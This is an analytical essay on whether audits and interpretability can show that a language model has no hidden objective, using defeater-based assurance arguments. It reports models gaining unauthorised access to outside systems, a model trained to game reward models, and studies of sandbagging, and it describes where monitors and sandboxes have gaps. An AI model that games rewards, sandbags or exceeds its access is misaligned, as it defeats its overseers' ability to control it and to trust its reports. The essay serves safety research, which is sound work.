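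In *Eliminative Argumentation* (2015), John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein of Carnegie Mellon University propose that confidence in a claim should grow as engineers identify defeaters and eliminate them. One of their examples is the claim that a light will turn on. Someone can doubt it in three ways:

- A rebutting defeater attacks the claim itself. The bulb might be broken.
- An undermining defeater attacks the evidence. The technician who reported a working bulb might have tested a different one.
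- An undercutting defeater attacks the inference. The technician may have checked the bulb, the power and the wiring, but the light could fail for another reason.

The last example is a catch-all in the form of a defeater. It challenges the step from "we have eliminated these faults" to "the light will turn on" without naming a fault. Stanford makes the same point about scientists who eliminate all but one of the theories they have thought of.

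Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein express confidence as the number of defeaters eliminated out of the number identified. If engineers have eliminated two out of three, they write 2|3, which does not mean a probability of 67%. The notation shows how many identified doubts remain, but the score also depends on how many the team thought of. A team that thought of three defeaters and eliminated them all has 3|3, while a more imaginative team might have 8|10 for the same system. To compare the two scores, a reader needs to know how hard each team looked for defeaters.

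In Assurance 2.0, their method for writing and judging such arguments, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby require a justification to be indefeasible, meaning that no credible new information would change the conclusion. This is close to Davey's condition that an explanation would remain the best if inquiry continued. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that engineers can't resolve every defeater. For example, engineers may design a system to tolerate two faults because they have good evidence that no mission will involve more, but a third fault could still occur. Bloomfield and Rushby call this a residual doubt, and would have the engineers estimate how likely it is and how bad the consequences would be, decide whether the risk is acceptable, and record the decision.

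This procedure works much better for a third fault than for a catch-all. Engineers know what a third fault is, so they can estimate how often it happens and what it would do, but they can't estimate either for a danger nobody has described. They may still be able to limit the damage by cutting the system off from the outside world, which restricts the harm it can do whatever goes wrong inside it.

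### Defeaters for the claim that a model has no hidden objective

A hidden objective is a goal that a model pursues and that its developers neither intended nor know about. Suppose auditors examined a language model's behaviour and activations, found no such goal, and concluded that it has none. The table lists defeaters for this conclusion, how the auditors could respond to each, and what doubt would remain.

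| The model has no hidden objective, unless ... | Possible response | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| it has already acted on one and nobody noticed | Search records of its past behaviour | The search may have missed some records, or the occasion may not have arisen |
| it behaves differently when it recognises a test | Compare its behaviour in tests and in real use | Real use may not include the situations that matter |
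| the auditors' tools can't find hidden objectives | Try the tools on models with planted objectives | Planted objectives may be easier to find |
| another reasonable analysis would have found one | Repeat the analysis with different settings and methods | Nobody has tried every method |
| it lies in the unexplained remainder | Measure the remainder and study what it affects | A small remainder can still matter on rare inputs |
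| it depends on an alien concept, or on one that the tools can't express | Use methods that allow more kinds of answer | The auditors may not recognise what they find |
| the claim is false for a reason that nobody has thought of | No direct response | Unknown |

The first defeater is more serious than it looks, as Anthropic found in 2026 when it searched for cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of its models' tests and found three incidents. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator, staff came across a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had its model Claude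 review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. This found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

The first scan had correctly identified three incidents, but because transcripts were missing, it could not support the claim that there were only three. The wider search is much better evidence, but it still relies on its first stage to flag the right transcripts and on Claude to recognise an incident. An objective inside a network is harder to find than these incidents, because the transcripts were in plain text and the auditors knew what they were looking for.

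If everyone accepted the auditors' answers to the first six defeaters, the score would be 6|7. No experiment could raise it to 7|7, because an experiment tests a particular possibility and the last row doesn't name one. The auditors could instead make a narrower claim. Researchers could certify that "the model refuses fewer than 10% of harmful requests without this direction" because that claim concerned a measurable quantity and a defined set of requests. Similarly, auditors could claim that the model hasn't used its access to send data outside the company. But such claims are weaker than the one people wanted, and someone has to think of each harmful action they should cover.

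### Audits of models with planted objectives

The third defeater is the easiest to test. Researchers give a model a hidden objective and ask people who don't know what it is to find it.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic trained a language model to have a hidden objective. During training, a reward model often scores a language model's answers, and these scores can be flawed. The researchers gave their model invented documents describing flaws in reward models, for instance that they give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws, and it began to exploit others from the documents. It had apparently learned the general objective of getting high scores from reward models, whether or not this helped the user.

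Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. The successful teams' methods included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and attempts to provoke the behaviour.

Four teams are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. If each team had the same chance of success, three successes out of four give a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 99% for that chance. The design also contributed to the teams' success, because the training data included documents that described the reward models' flaws in plain English. A goal that arises by accident might not leave such documents.

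Later studies used AI systems as auditors, so researchers can repeat the search many times. The table also includes a study of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) in which the searchers knew what kind of behaviour to look for.

| Study | Who searched | What they knew | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues (2025) | Four teams of people | Neither the objective nor the training | Three teams found the objective |
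| Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* | An AI agent, on the same model | Not the objective | It succeeded in 13% of attempts, or 42% when another agent combined many investigations |
| Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), *AuditBench* | An AI agent, on 56 models | Not which of 14 behaviours each model had | Success varied greatly with how the researchers had trained the model |
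| UK AI Security Institute (2025), *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* | A team of researchers, on five models | The kind of behaviour | They could not reliably tell which models were sandbagging |

The sandbagging study shows that knowing what to look for isn't always enough. Some of its five models were normal, so it also tested whether searchers could recognise a harmless model, which the other studies mostly don't do. Every model in *AuditBench* has a planted behaviour, so it is useful for comparing tools but can't show how often auditors would report a problem in a model that has none. To interpret a clean result, developers need to know both how often auditors find real problems and how often they report problems that don't exist.

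Sheshadri and colleagues also found that tools that did well when tested alone often failed to help the agent that used them. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only send prompts to the model and read its answers. This is evidence that access to a network's internals doesn't necessarily make an audit better. The three successful teams in the Anthropic study had access to both the internals and the training data, so we can't tell from their advantage over the fourth team which of the two mattered.

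Someone had already thought of every planted behaviour, so the studies measure how well auditors find ideas that are new to them but not to everyone. If auditors often fail at this, then finding nothing wrong in an ordinary model is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. If they nearly always succeed, that is encouraging about similar kinds of objectives, but a model could still have one that no one has thought of.

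### Different explanations from equally defensible analyses

The fourth defeater concerns auditors who have the same model and software but choose different settings. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much their conclusions would differ. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation that describes the system's general logic. Mahale argues that a circuit is useful for this purpose only if a second competent analyst would file something compatible.

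The study used GPT-2 small and the indirect object identification task. Mahale varied seven choices an analyst has to make, such as which search method to use, how to switch off a connection, how to score a circuit and which prompts to use. Every option came from a published implementation. A fixed rule then turned each circuit into a short statement of whether the behaviour depends mostly on the early, middle or late layers and whether the circuit is sparse, moderate or distributed. Of the 15,840 combinations of choices, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the study's threshold.

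The flip rate is the probability that two different combinations lead to different statements:

$$F=1-\frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of combinations that produced a statement, and $n_c$ is the number that produced statement $c$. The flip rate was 73.2%. The most common statement, produced by 41.1% of the combinations, was that the behaviour is distributed and depends mostly on the early layers. The next most common, produced by 28.5%, was that it is sparse and depends mostly on the late layers. An auditor could have reported either statement after a defensible analysis.

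Mahale proposes that evidence should count as filable only if the most common statement reaches a share of at least $1-\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the disagreement that the authorities will tolerate. Even a tolerance of 20% would require a share of 80%, nearly twice the actual share. Standardizing the scoring method, the choice with the largest effect, reduced the flip rate only to 59.4%.

The headline figure probably overstates how much careful auditors would disagree. About a third of the 7,561 circuits had only ten connections, and accuracy rose with circuit size from 51% to 95%. An accuracy of 51% is about what guessing between two names would give, so an auditor who checked whether each circuit does the task would reject many of the smallest ones. They passed because about half of the accepted circuits came from a scoring method that measures how much damage removing a circuit does, not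 whether the circuit works by itself.

Circuit size also accounts for much of the disagreement. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, and only by the layers they identified, the flip rate fell to 27.1%. Random circuits of matching size had a flip rate of 38.2%, so the searches do better than chance. But more than a quarter of such pairs still disagree about something as basic as where in the model the behaviour is located.

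Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits from different runs of one search were nearly interchangeable. In Mahale's study, two circuits agreed hardly more than chance would predict on which prompts they got right, so they don't look like versions of one mechanism. Mahale varied the method of analysis, whereas Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the prompts and repeated the same search, which probably explains much of the difference. Mahale worked alone, studied one small model on one task, and has planned but not yet reported a replication on a second model.

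The proposed test could prevent a company from filing whichever explanation suits it, because the company would have to declare all the defensible settings and report how many agree. Regulators wouldn't have to decide which setting is right. But people also draw up the list of settings, so it may be incomplete too. Mahale notes that the software lacks at least one defensible method from the literature.

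### Interpretability in developers' safety documents

Developers now publish arguments that look increasingly like safety cases. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, breaks its argument about misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, into numbered claims. One of them is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely", which is close to the claim that the model has no hidden objective. Anthropic supports it with four subordinate claims:

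- Experience with earlier Anthropic models suggests that such misalignment is unlikely.
- Experience with training processes that people deliberately designed to produce misalignment suggests that it is somewhat unlikely.
- It is somewhat unlikely that the particular training of these models produced it.
- The company's alignment assessment, its examination of the finished models, makes it unlikely.

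Interpretability evidence about a finished model would fall under the last of these claims, so the argument doesn't depend on it alone. The first three concern how models come to have hidden objectives, so they could count against an objective that no auditor has thought of, much as Perrin's argument counted against causes he had not listed. But they assume that the new models resemble the earlier ones in the ways that matter, and Anthropic lists as a limitation that models' capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

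Anthropic separately claims that "threat modeling is sufficient", meaning that the report considers the right dangers. This is the argument's closest approach to an explicit answer to the catch-all. Stating this is better than assuming it, because reviewers can then challenge it. Anthropic also argues that catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated", but it is noticeably less confident about this than about the claim that such misalignment is absent. If the catch-all is true, people have to rely on the claim that Anthropic is less confident about.

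In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 referred to the August report and kept its judgement that misalignment carries a low risk of catastrophe. The judgement about the new model thus rests partly on an argument written before its release. This is reasonable if the new model differs little from those in the report, so a reviewer should look for defeaters in the differences between them.

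So far, interpretability has been most clearly useful in explaining particular incidents. Readings of Mythos Preview's activations helped show that the model recognised some actions as transgressions while it took them. According to Transformer, Anthropic was "fairly confident" that the model was at least loosely trying to complete the user's task by unwanted means, rather than pursuing an unrelated hidden goal. The readings directly support the first part of this judgement, but they don't rule out a hidden goal, because activations that reveal one motive don't exclude others.

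Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI monitors models with classifiers that inspect the activations at every token a model produces. The classifiers pass possible concerns to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and available reasoning for signs such as unauthorised access, data theft and destructive behaviour. A classifier like this doesn't need a full account of how the model works, but someone has to decide which concerns it should recognise, and the investigators may never see an incident that it fails to flag.

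On 29 September OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. According to the Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the proposal rests on alignment training, containment and monitoring, and covers only reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which models learn from rewards. OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. This is a version of the catch-all, since engineers building a new aircraft can rely much more on a list of faults from the previous one. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a commentary on OpenAI's decision to cancel a model's release, thezvi doubted that the proposal would be enough but thought it would be "miles ahead of where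 we are today" if OpenAI fully implemented it.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) lists safety cases among the processes the company has introduced. It also describes several layers of protection, so that if one fails, others can prevent or limit harm. During training, when OpenAI is less certain that a model is aligned, it relies more on monitoring and on sandboxes, which are closed environments that restrict what the model can reach. It trains its most advanced models without live internet access. These restrictions apply whatever the model's objective is, so they are among the few protections that don't require a list of possible objectives. However, they still rely on a list of possible escape routes, and OpenAI has its strongest models search for more of these.

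OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* states that the company can't put a model in every possible environment, so it relies on proxies. These are fixed tests for known failures (such as bypassing restrictions or misleading users), observations from training and real use, and AI agents that try to provoke misbehaviour. None of these is an interpretability method. The agents that look for new failures are the part of the programme most likely to shrink the catch-all, but they are language models, and the models in *HypoSpace* repeatedly missed the same complex hypotheses.

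### Whether assurance should rely on interpretability

*How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a 2023 dialogue, discusses "enumerative safety", the idea of listing every feature in a model to confirm that none is deceptive. One participant was pessimistic about this approach and thought it would need to account for something like 99.9% of the model.

Another participant argued for such a high standard because GPT-2 gets most of the way to GPT-4 on the usual measure, which compares a model's performance with that of a damaged copy. An explanation that recovered 90% of GPT-4's performance might therefore cover only things that GPT-2 can also do and omit the abilities that make GPT-4 more dangerous. The participants thought that existing explanations were far from this standard. For one of the best-understood attention heads in GPT-2 small, researchers could account for 77% of its effect,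 or 30% to 40% with a more specific explanation. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, also from 2023, argued that whatever people want to achieve with interpretability, they could probably achieve it better by other means, especially if they want to counter deceptive alignment.

Two years later, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, was much more hopeful. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he hoped for an "MRI for AI", a scan with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. He would "bet strongly" on interpretability reaching this point within five to ten years, and set Anthropic the goal of using it to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He cited the audit with the planted objective as early practical experience.

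Amodei's case for interpretability depends partly on how badly the alternatives work. He compares asking a model whether it is deceptive to asking someone whether he is a terrorist. His goal is also more modest than enumerative safety, since a scan that finds most problems would be very valuable even if a clean scan proved little. Anthropic had found about 30 million features in one of its models, but he thought that even a small model might have a billion or more concepts, in which case Anthropic had found 3% or less of the concepts in its model.

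Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that it is a mistake to expect to explain AI models by tracing their smallest parts, just as meteorologists don't predict the weather by tracing molecules. A large model's weights take up terabytes, so an explanation short enough for a person to grasp must leave out nearly everything. It will tend to omit the edge cases, which are often where the risks arise. Hendrycks and Hiscott also list methods that looked promising at first but later disappointed, such as maps meant to show which parts of an image a model relied on. In a 2020 study, these maps barely changed when researchers replaced some of the model's layers with random values.

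Hendrycks and Hiscott's point about edge cases is strong, because a harmful mechanism may operate on very few inputs and contribute almost nothing to average measures of completeness. Their argument from size is weaker, because researchers can establish one property of a network without a short explanation of everything in it, as the certificates for attention heads and refusal showed. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to work from the top down, by finding and adjusting the patterns of activity that represent properties such as honesty. This avoids explaining each component, but researchers still have to decide which properties to look for, so it doesn't address unconceived dangers either.

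Neel Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind and co-authored the matrix account of group multiplication, once believed that interpretability was the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. He gives up this view in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025). He argues that people rightly distrust behavioural tests but don't hold interpretability to the same standard, although its tools are also error-prone. One of his reasons is that proving a negative is hard. Researchers who find no deceptive circuit can't easily tell whether they missed one, or whether ruling one out would require understanding 90% of the model or 99.99%.

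A reader's comment on Nanda's post suggested a way round this. If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, along with anything deceptive in it. Engineers could then remove the catch-all instead of having to rule it out. Nanda replied that a feature dictionary can carry information in ways its labels don't capture, so the "understood" part might contain information that no one had understood. He allowed that a stricter definition of understanding might fix this, but doubted that researchers could meet it. Another comment pointed out that no explanation so far accounted for more than about 20% to 50% of even the tiny part of a model it addressed.

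A different reply tried to shorten the list of hypotheses by arguing that a capable and nearly aligned model has only two stable options: it can help people align its successors, or deceive people while preserving its own goals. Interpretability would then only need to show whether the level of deception is high or low. That would be a far easier problem, but the claim that there are only two options is itself a theory about advanced AI systems, and may have unconceived alternatives.

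Nanda concludes that developers should use interpretability alongside other methods, including reading a model's written reasoning and testing its behaviour. He told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", simple classifiers that look for a chosen property in a model's activations. In December 2025, Nanda (2025) explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that his team had stopped aiming for complete understanding and turned to work it could test on present models. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also treat interpretability as one method among many, and they list false confidence from partial understanding as one of its risks.

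The value of a portfolio depends on whether its methods miss different things. Suppose three methods each miss 30% of hidden objectives. If their failures are independent, only 2.7% of the objectives escape all three. But if 10% are undetectable by all three methods, and failures are independent for the rest, about 11% escape all three, although each method still misses 30%. Adding more methods with the same blind spot cannot bring the figure below 10%. A second feature dictionary therefore adds little to a portfolio that already has one, while a method with different assumptions, such as a search of the training data, adds more even if it misses more on its own.
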